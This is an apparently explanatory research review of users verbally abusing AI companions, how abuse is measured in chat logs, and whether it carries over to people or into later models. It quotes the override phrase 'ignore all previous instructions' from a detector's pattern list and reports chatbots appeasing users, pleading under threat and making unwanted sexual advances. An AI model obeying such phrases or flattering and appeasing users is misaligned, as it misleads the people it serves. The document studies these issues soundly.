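# Abuse of AI companions: effects on users and on models trained on the logs

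## What abuse of an AI companion is and why people worry about it

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses as a friend, partner or confidant. Some users insult, threaten or degrade their companions. The practice drew wide notice in January 2022, when the technology site Futurism published *Men Are Creating AI Girlfriends and Then Verbally Abusing Them* (Bardhan, 2022). The article described users of Replika, a smartphone app for creating AI companions, who berated their chatbots and posted the conversations on Reddit. One man said that he berated his chatbot every time it "would try and speak up", and that this went on for hours. Another routinely insulted the chatbot one day, apologized the next, and then went back to friendly talk. A third said that he told his chatbot it was designed to fail and threatened to uninstall the app, and that "she begged me not to."

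A day later, Fortune published *Men are creating AI girlfriends, verbally abusing them, and bragging about it* (Taylor, 2022). The article described a user who pretended to hit his chatbot and pull its hair, then came back to ask its forgiveness. It also compared such abuse to domestic violence. Other Replika users mostly disliked what they saw. Taylor found a consensus on Reddit against berating the chatbots, and Bardhan noted that most of the conversations people posted were affectionate. One horrified poster wondered whether real AIs would some day dig up the "old histories" and form opinions about them. Another, whom Taylor quotes, argued that practising abuse in private might lead to abuse of real people, but also that a chatbot was a far better target than a person.

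This evidence is thin. It comes from a handful of anonymous people, most of whom wanted an audience, on a forum whose moderators deleted the worst posts. Nobody could tell from it how common the behaviour was. Even the number of Replika users was uncertain. Taylor put it at about 7 million and Jezebel, a few weeks later, at 2.5 million. Taylor wrote of the psychological effects that "No known studies have been conducted", and pointed to research on violent video games as the closest comparison, though researchers disagreed about those effects too.

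In Jezebel's *People Are Creating Sexbot Girlfriends and Treating Them as Punching Bags* (2022), Replika's co-founder Eugenia Kuyda suggested that a safe place to take out anger might do users good. This is a version of the catharsis hypothesis, which claims that venting anger on a harmless target lowers later aggression. The AI ethicist Olivia Gambelin replied that someone who repeatedly acts out abuse is building a habit, whether the target is a person or a machine. Caroline Sinder, who works on AI and abuse, thought it was too early to say. She also worried about the employees or researchers who may have to read the conversations, a group the others had not mentioned.

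### What counts as a companion

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of AI companions that discourage users from leaving, defines a companion as conversational AI that provides social companionship, whether as friend, mentor, relative or lover. The definition fits Replika well but is less useful for deciding whether a general assistant counts as a companion when someone has fallen in love with it.

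People also form relationships with general-purpose chatbots. Tait (2026), in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners*, describes a woman in Massachusetts who began by using AI to count the calories in her dogs' food and now has a romantic relationship with a customised version of Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model. "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," she says. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people sometimes form such relationships unintentionally while using a chatbot for work. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika and interviewed 30, found people using ChatGPT as an emotional confidant and Replika as a writing assistant. All the participants spent more than three hours a week with the chatbot, so the study is better evidence that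 these uses overlap than of how common the overlap is.

*A Life of Its Own* (2026) concludes that companions and assistants increasingly run on the same software, and that a companion is distinguished by its relational purpose. This report therefore counts a chatbot as a companion if a person treats it as a friend, partner or confidant, whether or not its maker built it for that. Under this definition, a company selling an office assistant may also hold companion conversations, which can't be identified from the product's name.

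### What counts as abuse

An abusive interaction consists of insults, threats, degradation or coercion that a user aims at the chatbot itself. The last few words matter most. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, separate hostility toward the model from pressure to make it misbehave, and both of these from requests for harmful content. A user who asks for a racist joke wants toxic text, but is not attacking the chatbot. (Replika users have also complained of chatbots that insulted *them*. That is a real problem and a different one.)

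Pál, Zsido and Basler (2026), in *If it doesn't have a soul, it doesn't hurt?*, adapted a standard scale of bullying among people into a questionnaire about how people treat AI. They dropped items that make no sense for software, such as physical harm and social exclusion, and reworded six others. Respondents rate how often they have sent an AI threatening or rude messages, made sexually offensive comments to it, tried to frighten it, called it names, teased it, or told it they would not like it unless it did what they said. Pál and colleagues call this "bullying-like" behaviour because bullying in the ordinary sense requires a victim who can be harmed. The item on teasing shows that the boundary of abuse is unclear. Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, point out that many insults to AI assistants may be playful or a way to let off steam, and that nobody can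 tell without the surrounding context.

Four things look like abuse in a transcript and need keeping apart from it.

Frustration at a failed task is the hardest to tell apart from abuse, because the words can be identical. "You're useless" is an insult whether it follows a broken spreadsheet or an evening of deliberate cruelty. The company Searchable traced 52 percent of hostile messages to ignored instructions, wrong or invented answers and misread requests, according to a Taiwanese news report, *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026). Frustration is directed at a problem other than the chatbot itself and tends to stop when that problem is fixed, whereas the Replika user with the daily routine had no task that could fail.

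Testing a system's limits follows a different pattern from abuse. Zeng and colleagues found that attempts to override a model's instructions cluster in the first message of a conversation, often as a template that many users have copied, while insults and threats build up as the conversation goes on. Someone who pastes such a template is in a sense coercing the software, but wants to see what it will do. Threatening to delete a companion unless it declares its love is the kind of coercion relevant to this report, because the threat uses the relationship.

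Two people can agree to write a torture scene together without either of them abusing the other, and many users write such scenes with chatbots. Sinder distinguished sexual role-play, which she thought could be a safe way to explore, from using a chatbot solely to practise abusive language and fantasies. Zeng and colleagues counted fiction and role-play as false alarms when they audited their abuse detector by hand and by model. But fiction is hard to separate from abuse, because a companion cannot agree to a scene in the way a person can, and the men in the 2022 reports also typed out imaginary blows. A workable test is whether the user has set up characters and a story or is addressing the companion as itself, as part of their ongoing relationship. Many conversations will fall between the two.

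A user who recounts abuse they have suffered is not abusing the companion. Someone who tells a companion what her ex-husband used to call her will type the same words he used. A filter that looks for insults will flag her message, and a company that acts on the flag will warn or suspend a victim for confiding. Companions attract this kind of disclosure, so the error is more likely with them than with a coding tool. The auditors in Zeng and colleagues' study counted a message as abuse only if the hostile words were the user's own, in the user's own voice, and aimed at the chatbot, which excludes quotation.

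At least one large company, Anthropic, now draws similar lines. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) extended its rules to abusive behaviour toward its models from 12 November. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) quotes the rule as barring "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" and exempting ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, testing and research. This is a much higher bar than the definition above, which counts a single vicious message as an abusive interaction, because the ban is reserved for people who are cruel repeatedly and for no discernible purpose. The difference makes sense, since a researcher loses little by counting a stray insult as abuse, but a company that bans people for stray insults will ban a great many.

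### Why a chatbot might not be like a stalled car

Concern about abuse of AI companions starts from anthropomorphism, attributing human traits such as feelings or intentions to something that is not human. Few observers think that swearing at a car or printer makes people treat other people worse, but companion apps encourage anthropomorphism with names, faces and a memory of earlier conversations. *Tool or Companion?* argues that a warm tone and an apparent personality have the same effect in general assistants.

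The best-known explanation of why people treat computers socially is "computers are social actors", a line of research that Reeves and Nass began. Lima and Morisseau describe its central finding: people apply the social habits they use with each other to computers, but not to toasters, because computers imitate human intelligence. According to Pál and colleagues, people can do this without believing that the machine is conscious. Manoli and colleagues interviewed people who described deep attachments to chatbots but denied that the chatbots had "real" human qualities.

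Early studies of insults complicate this picture. Jabberwacky was a chatbot that went online in 1997 for entertainment and company. In *Stupid computer! Abuse and social identities*, De Angeli and Carpenter analysed 146 conversations from its logs for 22 November 2004. They included every conversation with more than 20 messages from the user and a random selection of shorter ones. About a tenth of the common word stems in the users' messages were insulting or obscene. Fourteen conversations were mainly about hard-core sex, and users continued these for ten turns on average even though the chatbot could contribute nothing on the subject.

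The one-tenth figure is a share of common word stems, not of messages or users, and including every long conversation overrepresents the keenest visitors. But these people were chatting of their own accord. In an earlier study, De Angeli asked volunteers to talk to a chatbot for a week and hand in their logs, which contained less abuse and milder abuse.

Users insulted Jabberwacky both as a person and as a machine. They called it a liar when its answers changed, which only makes sense if it could intend to deceive, and called it stupid when they wanted to stress that it was a machine. De Angeli and Carpenter read the abuse as a way of asserting rank, master over slave, and suggested that in this setting it might be the norm rather than antisocial behaviour. De Angeli and Brahnam (2008), in *I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners*, also studied talk with Jabberwacky and concluded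 that people treat a talking computer as "something not quite an object yet not quite human". According to Lima and Morisseau, De Angeli and Brahnam also concluded that users knew their words were harmless.

The central fear about users is carry-over, meaning that how someone deals with an AI changes how they treat people. "Computers are social actors" describes the opposite direction, in which people apply their habits with other people to machines. This makes carry-over plausible but does not establish it. If users mentally separate people from things that are not quite human, their cruelty might well stay confined to the latter.

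Finding that the same people are cruel to both AI and other people does not establish carry-over, because they may simply be cruel in general. Lima and Morisseau cite a study by Strait and colleagues in which people who were abusive toward robots were also more often abusive in their general tweeting. Strait's group attributed this to individual differences in antisocial tendency. Some authors call carry-over "spillover", but Manoli and colleagues use that word for cases where a bad experience with one AI makes people think worse of AI in general.

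### How an insult can reach a later model

A chat log is the stored record of a conversation, including the user's turns, the model's replies and any ratings. Jabberwacky is a simple example of how logs can shape a chatbot's later replies. The program added what users typed to a database and chose its replies by comparing the current conversation with past ones, so it could in principle have repeated one visitor's insult to the next. This mostly did not happen because filtering removed the great majority of the abuse.

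Developers train modern language models by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers until the output changes in the direction they want. The models do not look up old conversations in the way just described. Developers can use conversation logs at three stages of training.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict each next piece of text in a very large corpus from what came before it. In its basic form, pretraining does not distinguish between speakers, so if the corpus contains an abusive conversation, the model learns to predict the insult as well as the reply. These conversations can also come from outside the company's own servers. Users post them on public forums, as Replika's did, and researchers release collections of them, such as the million conversations from which Zeng and colleagues drew their sample.

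Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples to shape how a model behaves. For a chatbot, the examples are often conversations, and the model learns to produce replies that fit what the user has just written. Developers can use loss masking so that the model reads chosen text, such as the user's turns, without learning to produce it. The new model then doesn't learn to imitate users' insults, but it still learns to imitate the old model's replies to them, including any grovelling ones.

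Preference data consists of ratings or comparisons of replies. Training on it makes a model more likely to give the kind of reply people favoured, so the model learns users' preferences more than their words. Suppose a man threatens to delete his companion, sees two possible replies, one pleading and one calm, and picks the pleading one. If enough users choose this way and the developer trains on their choices, a later model will plead more readily, possibly with users who never threatened anything. Zeng and colleagues suspect a milder effect of this kind in ordinary assistants, where models trained on human comparisons may learn to appease users with a quick apology instead of a correction. Their data fit that explanation but do not prove it.

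A Jezebel article on Replika quoted a warning that chatbots "often learn from the ways all users treat them", with Microsoft's Tay, which picked up racist talk from people online, as the example. The warning is a fair description of Tay and Jabberwacky, but for present-day companions it conflates two processes. Abuse can change the replies of one user's companion without any training, either within a conversation or through a memory feature that carries earlier chats forward. It reaches a new model and other users only if someone decides to collect the text and train on it.

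Abuse of an AI companion raises two questions: what it does to the user who commits it, and what the logs do to later models. Answering the first requires following people, and answering the second requires training models and comparing them. Either effect can also occur without the other. A man might berate his companion for years without treating anyone he knows worse, but leave logs that would train a model to write cringing replies. Deleting the logs would protect the company's next model, but the abuse could still change how a user treats his wife.

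## Measuring abuse in chat logs and finding who commits it

To measure abuse in chat logs, a researcher first defines what counts as abuse and who must be its target. The researcher then chooses a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, and runs it over the logs. Someone has to read a sample of the results to see how often the classifier is wrong before the researcher can report a rate per message, per conversation or per user. Published figures range from under 1 percent to more than 25 percent, and much of that spread comes from differences in these steps.

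### Toxic text is not the same as abuse of the chatbot

Most ready-made classifiers score toxicity, meaning how rude, hateful, sexual or violent a text is. A toxicity score doesn't show who the writer is attacking. "You're a worthless piece of junk", "my brother says I'm a worthless piece of junk" and "write a villain who calls his servant a worthless piece of junk" could all score high, but only the first attacks the chatbot. "Say you love me or I'll delete you tonight" is coercive but contains no rude words, so it might score low.

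Zeng and colleagues searched for abuse in 777,453 English conversations with 25 models, containing about 1.5 million user messages, from April to August 2023. The conversations came from Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing language models, and a related demonstration page. One detector was a list of text patterns for hostility toward the assistant, such as "you are useless" or "ignore all previous instructions". The other was OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores text for harassment, hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm.

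The pattern list flagged 2.12 percent of user messages. The moderation tool flagged 1.10 percent for harassment or hate, including only a tenth of the messages the pattern list flagged. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.12.

To find out why, the researchers checked 223 messages that the moderation tool had flagged for harassment or hate but the pattern list had not. Eighteen of them, or 8 percent, attacked the chatbot. Most of the others asked it to produce something toxic, such as a racist story, so a company that counted all of these flags as abuse would greatly overestimate it.

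The pattern list had other errors. Of its matches for jailbreaks (attempts to override a model's instructions), 82 percent were genuine. The share fell to 49 percent for threats, 30 percent for insults and 12 percent for profanity, because the same words turn up in fiction, pasted text and code. A pattern meant to catch impatient demands also matched harmless requests to answer "yes or no".

These percentages depend on checks by a language model, Claude Opus 4.8 Max, which makes mistakes too. It judged each message without seeing the rest of the conversation, so it had little chance of telling cruelty from frustration at a failed task. One of the researchers relabelled 107 items without seeing the model's answers and agreed with it on 83 to 100 percent, depending on the task. But profanity was the only pattern category in that comparison, so nobody has checked the model's judgements on insults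 and threats.

### What happens when abuse is rare

Even a fairly accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if abuse is uncommon. Suppose that a company holds 1,000,000 conversations and that 3 percent of them are abusive. Its classifier catches 90 percent of the abusive conversations and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Abusive | Not abusive | Total |
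|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 27,000 | 48,500 | 75,500 |
| Not flagged | 3,000 | 921,500 | 924,500 |
| Total | 30,000 | 970,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 27,000 of the 75,500 flagged conversations are abusive, so the classifier's precision is 36 percent. Its recall, the share of abusive conversations that it flags, is 90 percent. If the company published its flag rate as its abuse rate, it would report 7.6 percent, two and a half times the true figure. If it sorted or deleted logs based on the flags alone, it would be wrong about nearly two in three flagged conversations.

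Even if the classifier caught every abusive conversation, precision would rise only to 38 percent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to 1 percent would raise it to 74 percent, because there are 32 harmless conversations for every abusive one. If only 0.9 percent of conversations were abusive, just 14 percent of those flagged by the original classifier would be abusive.

A researcher who knows both error rates can work back to the true rate:

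true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.0755 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.03, which is correct. But the result is very sensitive to the error rates. If the company believed its false-alarm rate was 6 percent when it was 5, the formula would give 1.8 percent instead of 3 percent. The company therefore has to measure the error rates on its own conversations, because a false-alarm rate measured on a coding assistant may be far too low for an app full of role-play.

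Zeng and colleagues corrected their count for false alarms by multiplying the size of each group of flagged messages by that group's measured precision. They estimated that the flags were correct for 39.5 percent of the 28,515 messages flagged only by the pattern list, 8.1 percent of the 13,244 flagged only by the moderation tool's harassment and hate categories, and 35 percent of the 3,240 flagged by both. That leaves about 13,470 messages, or 0.90 percent of all user messages, down from an uncorrected 3.00 percent. The paper also gives a figure of 4.96 percent, but that includes messages flagged only for sexual, violent or self-harm content, so the 0.90 percent is not a correction of it.

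Even 0.90 percent is too high for abuse in the sense that matters here, because about half of the genuine matches on the pattern list were jailbreaks and similar pressure, or demands for sexual content. Counting only profanity, insults and threats, and multiplying each by its precision, gives a rate of about 0.13 percent, or one message in 800.

Correcting for false alarms doesn't account for missed cases. One of the researchers read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found mistreatment in four, all of it pressure for particular content or role-play. That sample is too small, and drawn from too narrow a part of the data, to estimate how many cases were missed. But the detectors left about 1.4 million messages unflagged, so if even 1 percent contained mistreatment, the missed cases would outnumber the ones found.

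All these rates also describe people who came to a website to test models, many of them with explicit or adversarial prompts. They don't transfer to companions. (One of the three researchers, Hasan, works at Microsoft, which sells AI assistants, though the conversations came from a public research release.)

### Messages, conversations and users

Measured rates of toxicity depend on the classifier and on whether researchers count messages or conversations. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had made public through shared links. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9 percent of user messages as toxic, and 6.8 percent of conversations contained at least one flagged message. With Detoxify, a free classifier, the figures were 4.1 and 9.7 percent.

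Neither classifier identifies the target, so these figures are weak evidence of how often people abuse the chatbot. People also choose which conversations to share by link, and may keep their worst ones private. The same OpenAI tool flagged about 6 percent of user messages in WildChat, a collection from people who let researchers keep their logs in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. Rates also differ by product. The OpenAI tool found toxic user text in 1.7 percent of conversations with Perplexity, which people use mainly for searching, and in 7.9 percent of those with Gemini.

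Longer conversations give users more chances to be abusive. In Zeng and colleagues' data, the average conversation had fewer than two user messages. Among conversations with at least twelve user messages, the detector flagged hostile language in 0.53 percent of second messages and 1.25 percent of twelfth messages. A companion chat may continue for months. If a company stores it as one conversation, the rate of abuse per conversation will approach the share of users who have ever been rude, which is a very different measure from those in the Chatbot Arena data.

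The rate per user is often the most useful of the three for policy. If 1 percent of messages are abusive, everyone may send one abusive message in every hundred, or one user in a hundred may send only abuse. In the second case, a company could deal with most of the abuse by contacting a few people. Zeng and colleagues couldn't tell these cases apart because the public release of their data has no user identifiers. A company whose customers log in can count users directly.

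### Companions, screenshots and children's keyboards

The largest studies of companion conversations rely on what users chose to post. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 30,000 screenshots posted in 2022 and 2023 to Reddit forums for users of Replika, Character.AI, Chai and similar apps. A vision-language model extracted the text and identified the speakers, with about 90 percent accuracy. OpenAI's moderation tool then scored each message. In 26.8 percent of the dialogues, at least one message scored above 0.5 out of 1 for harassment, sexual content, violence or self-harm.

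That figure is not a rate of abuse, because it includes sex scenes and the chatbots' own words, and the screenshots are short excerpts that people chose to share. Forum users also rewarded extremes. When someone posted a harmful reply from a chatbot, humour was the most common theme in the comments.

The harassment counts in Chu and colleagues' study support a weaker claim than their conclusion that users overwhelmingly start the harmful exchanges. The researchers recorded when each party's messages first crossed the threshold. Users led at the first turn shown, by 827 cases to 679, but chatbots led at each of the next three turns. Over all four turns, chatbots had 2,339 first cases and users had 1,947. Chatbots sent about a fifth more messages than users, which is enough to explain that gap. The screenshots may also omit the start of a conversation, and with it the start of a quarrel. The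 evidence that users go first is stronger for sexual content, where they led by 674 to 383 at the first turn.

The study also examined how chatbots replied to harmful messages. GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, sorted the replies into five types, including playing along, retaliating and politely refusing. The chatbots played along with about 45 percent of harassing messages and 60 to 70 percent of sexual and violent ones, and seldom refused. These figures are rough, since GPT-4.1's labels matched human judgement in only 61 percent of a sample of 100. The playing-along category also combines continuing a fight scene as the user asked with accepting a stream of insults, which may encourage the abuse.

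*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also studied Replika, but it measured harmful behaviour by the chatbot, and its figures are easy to misread as rates of abuse by users. The researchers analysed 35,390 conversation excerpts and posts from 10,149 people, looking for behaviour such as Replika making sexual advances after a user had said no, or telling a user "You're a failure." They found harmful behaviour in 29 percent. Harassment and violence made up 34 percent of the harmful cases, and verbal abuse and hate 9 percent.

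Monitoring companies can see private conversations that people would not post publicly, but alarming findings also help these companies sell their products. Aura, which makes an app that parents use to monitor their children's phones, announced in a December 2025 press release that just over a third of children's companionship chats with AI turned violent, and that the figure was 44 percent among 11-year-olds. *The dark side of how kids are using AI*, an article in The Week, pointed out that Aura is in the monitoring business and that its findings still awaited peer review.

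*How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, a peer-reviewed paper by Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, followed in July 2026. It analysed what 3,363 young people typed into 88 AI apps between January and September 2025. Six of the nine authors work for Aura, and two of those hold shares in it. The researchers grouped the text into "user-app-days", each containing everything one user typed into one app on one day, and used a language model to sort these by theme. Violence appeared in 15 percent of user-app-days and at least once for 21 percent of users. Users also typed more words per day about violence than about any other theme.

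The 15 percent and the press release's "third" are probably the same finding with different denominators. Aura's release put companionship at 42 percent of children's AI use, and The Week reported that 37 percent of that was violent, which comes to 15.5 percent of all use. The press release's figure excludes days when children only did homework or looked things up, which makes violence seem more than twice as common.

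Neither figure measures abuse of a chatbot. Maheux and colleagues counted any message that describes or inflicts violence, including role-play, so a child writing an adventure story and a child threatening a companion would both count. In one of their made-up examples, a character blocks a punch. The app recorded only what the child typed, so the researchers couldn't see whether the chatbot had introduced the violence.

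The age pattern is also uncertain. Violence appeared on 15 to 24 percent of days among users under 12 and on 6 to 8 percent among those aged 16 and 17. But the records list eight users as one-year-olds, so some parents evidently entered the wrong age or let someone else use the device. Older teenagers may also be better at avoiding the monitored keyboard. The study is good evidence that violent role-play is common among children whose parents installed this app, but it can't show how many children are cruel to a companion.

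### Who abuses chatbots

Research on this subject began with the gender of the chatbot being abused. In 2021, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser published ConvAbuse, a dataset for training and testing programs that detect abuse of conversational AI. Zeng and colleagues, who borrowed from its categories, write that this research often found gendered verbal abuse of chatbots that presented as female, but that it used small samples and came before today's language models. The Chatbot Arena data can't be used to update that finding, because its users talked to models with names like vicuna-13b rather than to a companion with a woman's name and face.

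The best evidence on the abusers themselves is the survey by Pál and colleagues. In November and December 2024 they questioned 289 adults recruited online, with an average age of 23. Participants rated six items on threats, name-calling, teasing and similar behaviour toward AI from 1 (never) to 5 (always), so totals could range from 6 to 30. The average total was 7.86, so most people reported little or none of this behaviour.

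Respondents also answered questions about bullying other people and about being bullied. The researchers called a score high if it was more than one standard deviation above the average, and divided the sample into four groups.

| Group | People | Average score for bullying-like behaviour toward AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| High on both bullying and being bullied | 25 | 14.92 |
| High on bullying only | 11 | 11.64 |
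| High on being bullied only | 29 | 6.69 |
| High on neither | 224 | 7.04 |

People who both bully and are bullied scored about twice as high for harshness to AI as people involved in neither. They also scored higher than people who only bully, but that group had just 11 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance. People who are bullied but don't bully others were no harsher to AI than people involved in neither.

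The researchers then used regression, which estimates how each factor relates to the outcome when the others stay fixed. Men scored higher than women (8.11 against 7.19), and frequent users of AI scored higher than infrequent ones (8.42 against 6.87). Frequent users have more occasions to be rude, which may partly explain their higher scores. Social anxiety and skill with AI had no clear relationship with the score once the model included the other factors.

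Two analyses seem to contradict each other on bullying. Being bullied predicts less abuse of AI in the regression, with a coefficient of −0.255, but more in a mediation model, which tests whether the link between two things runs through a third. In the mediation model, socially anxious people reported more bullying by others, and people who had been bullied more reported more abuse of AI.

The sign changes because the two models treat bullying of other people differently. The regression includes it, along with a term that lets the effect of being bullied depend on how much someone bullies. If the researchers entered the raw scores, as the size of the coefficients suggests, then each extra point of being bullied changes the AI score by

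−0.255 + 0.022 × (score for bullying others).

The −0.255 is therefore the effect of having been bullied for someone who scores zero for bullying others, which is impossible because the scale starts at 8. At 8, the score of someone who never bullies, the effect is about −0.08, so those who have been bullied more are slightly less abusive toward AI. The effect reaches zero at 11.6, close to the sample's average of 12, and is about +0.19 at 20. Having been bullied goes with more abuse of AI only among people who also bully others more than average.

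The mediation model leaves out bullying of others, which overlaps heavily with being bullied. Of the 54 people who scored high on being bullied, 25 also scored high on bullying, compared with only 11 of the other 235. When the groups in the table are combined, the 54 average 10.5 on abuse of AI and everyone else averages 7.3, even though those who were only bullied have the lowest score of any group. Being bullied looks like a risk factor in that model largely because so many of the bullied are also bullies. A company that read only the mediation result might treat every bullied, anxious user as a likely abuser, which the rest of the data contradict.

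The same problem affects the paper's conclusion that a history of bullying is not enough by itself to predict abuse of AI. That conclusion rests on a coefficient for someone who scores zero on being bullied, which is also impossible. In the direct comparison, people who only bully scored 4.6 points higher than uninvolved people, a difference unlikely to be due to chance even with such a small group.

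The survey has limits. Respondents reported on their own behaviour, and almost three-quarters of them were women, so the estimate for men comes from 76 people. Most respondents (78.5 percent) had never used Character.AI, the only companion app on the survey's list, while 93 percent had used ChatGPT. The results are therefore mainly about how people treat general assistants, and people attached to a companion may behave differently.

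### Why a correlation can't show that abuse changed anyone

People who abuse chatbots differ from other users in ways that probably predate their use of chatbots. ChatGPT was two years old at the time of the survey and the respondents were mostly in their twenties, so much of the bullying they reported probably happened before they used AI. If a later survey finds that people who berate their AI companions also shout at their partners more often, it would not show whether abuse of AI carries over to people, because the same people may have been prone to both all along.

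A study on Reddit illustrates how people bring existing hostility to chatbots. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited users whose comments moderators had removed as toxic to talk with a chatbot about their behaviour. Of the 150 conversations the researchers read closely, 21 percent included some hostility, and people with a more hostile record were less likely to have a positive conversation. The chatbots were raising an awkward subject with strangers, so the 21 percent is not an estimate of how often people abuse companions. Although a hostile record makes abuse more likely, it is not enough to identify an abuser, since about four in five conversations had no hostility even in this group.

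Selection affects comparisons between products in the same way. In Zeng and colleagues' data, the share of conversations with flagged harassment ranged from 0.54 percent for Claude 1 to 7.21 percent for fastchat-t5-3b, a small open model. The models differed most in users' opening messages, sent before the model had replied, where the rate ranged from 0.20 to 7.03 percent. After a reply, it ranged only from 0.34 to 2.26 percent. Most of the difference therefore came from who chose to use each model and what they had come to do. A companion app with unusually abusive users may likewise have attracted people who were already abusive, rather than made its users abusive.

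Statistical adjustment accounts only for differences that researchers have measured. They could compare abusive and non-abusive companion users of the same sex, with the same hours of use and the same history of bullying. The two groups might still differ in temper, drinking, or how many had recently divorced, and any of these could lead someone to insult both their companion and their colleagues. To show that abusing the companion changed how a user treats people, researchers would need to know how the user treated people before the abuse began, and how the user would have treated them without it.

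## Experiments on whether treatment of an AI carries over to people

An experiment can avoid this problem by randomly assigning who treats an AI harshly, so that the groups start out alike on average. Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human Is AI?*, came closest to running such an experiment. They told supervisors to blame ChatGPT, praise it, get angry with it or stay neutral, then examined how those supervisors wrote to a subordinate who had made a mistake.

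### Blaming ChatGPT, then writing to a subordinate

In July 2025, Bernays and colleagues recruited 200 employed Americans with supervisory duties. Each worked with OpenAI's GPT-4o on a crisis at an imaginary toy company. Participants first had the model draft a public statement about a toy that had led to health complaints, then used an assigned tone to ask twice for a better draft. The blame group told the model that it should feel ashamed of its answer, and the praise group told it to feel proud. The researchers had given participants a definition of the emotion and an example of how to express it. Participants then asked the model, in the same tone, whether the company should warn its customers if doing so might destroy the business.

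Participants then received an email from a subordinate called Jamie, who admitted forgetting a critical testing step in a newly released product. They had five minutes to reply in 50 to 100 words, as they would in real life and without help from AI. Two raters, who knew neither the hypotheses nor which group each participant was in, scored 151 replies from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). The replies were harsher after blame than after praise.

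| Rating of the email | Average after blame (standard deviation) | Average after praise (standard deviation) | d |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Negative emotion | 2.21 (1.47) | 1.38 (0.81) | 0.70 |
| Hostility | 2.08 (1.38) | 1.21 (0.59) | 0.82 |
| Disappointment | 2.78 (1.78) | 1.61 (1.10) | 0.79 |

The last column is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. For negative emotion the calculation is

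d = (2.21 − 1.38) ÷ √((1.47² + 0.81²) ÷ 2) = 0.83 ÷ 1.19 = 0.70

Bernays and colleagues report the averages and standard deviations but not Cohen's d or the size of each group, so this calculation assumes equal groups. By convention, a d of 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. If each group wrote about 38 emails, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.2, or from a small effect to a very large one. The emails were mostly mild. Even after blame, the average hostility score was only about one point above the bottom of the scale.

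The biggest weakness is that the difference is between blame and praise, while Bernays and colleagues report no difference in the emails between blame and the neutral tone. Blaming a chatbot may have made people harsher, or praising one may equally have made them gentler. The study was too small to settle whether blame is worse than ordinary use, which is the comparison that matters for abuse. With 38 people per group and the usual correction for comparing several pairs of groups, it would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about two times in three.

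Another problem for the result is that if hostility toward a machine spills onto the next person, people who had just been angry at GPT-4o should also have written harsher emails, and Bernays and colleagues report no such effect. Perhaps blame carried over because it was so close to what the email required. Participants in the blame group had spent several minutes criticising poor work in a story about a faulty product, with a model phrase to copy, and then had to write to someone whose poor work had affected another product. They may have just kept criticising. That would still be carry-over, but between two nearly identical tasks a few minutes apart, and it might not extend to a conversation at home that evening.

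It is also unclear whether the researchers planned this comparison in advance. They describe their first analysis, of how much GPT-4o's answers improved, as preregistered, meaning they published the plan before collecting the data, but they don't say this of the email analysis. It is safer to treat the email result as exploratory, especially since four groups allow six comparisons on each rating and the only significant differences they report are between blame and praise. The three ratings also aren't independent confirmations, because the same two people scored the same emails on all of them.

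Some of the paper's statistics are inconsistent. For hostility, Bernays and colleagues report t = 3.68 and p = .013. (The t statistic measures how large a difference is relative to its uncertainty, and p is the chance of a difference at least that large if there were no real effect.) The standard Tukey correction for four groups reproduces the p of .032 they report for negative emotion, but for a t of 3.68 it gives about .002. The t and p values for disappointment have the same mismatch. The averages and standard deviations fit the t values, so the p values are probably wrong. If so, the evidence for these two ratings is a little stronger than the reported p values suggest. Among other slips, the abstract links anger to less concern for the company's interests in GPT-4o's advice, whereas the results section links that change to blame.

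The exclusions matter more. Of the 200 recruits, two failed an attention check. Another 19 had evidently pasted the email task into an AI tool, because their replies contained "oblivious", a word the researchers had requested in invisible white text. That leaves 179 people, but the researchers analysed only 151 emails. They mention several screening steps but don't account for the missing 28. If people who felt silly scolding a chatbot were more likely to drop out of the blame group, those who remained may have been harsher to begin with, and random assignment would no longer guarantee a fair comparison.

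Even a flawless version of this study would be weak evidence about the Replika users who berated their companions. Assigning the tone allows a causal conclusion, but a person told to blame a chatbot may feel no contempt for it. The chatbot was also a work tool, the session was short, and telling software that it should be ashamed of a press release is milder than threatening to delete an AI partner.

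Other experiments that assign people to treat an AI badly and then measure how they treat a person are hard to find. In 2025 Lima and Morisseau were still calling for controlled experiments, combined with studies that follow users over time. *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026) is related, but its 201 participants only watched robots being mistreated. Each answered questionnaires after watching a video of about 35 seconds in which someone either tore the legs off a spider-like robot or kicked and pushed a two-legged one. Watching cruelty to a robot may affect people, but not necessarily in the same way as practising it.

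### Working with an AI instead of a person

Most experiments in this area vary whether people interact with an AI or a human, or what kind of AI they interact with. These experiments don't require participants to be cruel. If interacting with an AI is enough to change how people treat each other, it is more plausible that abusing one would too, but this remains untested.

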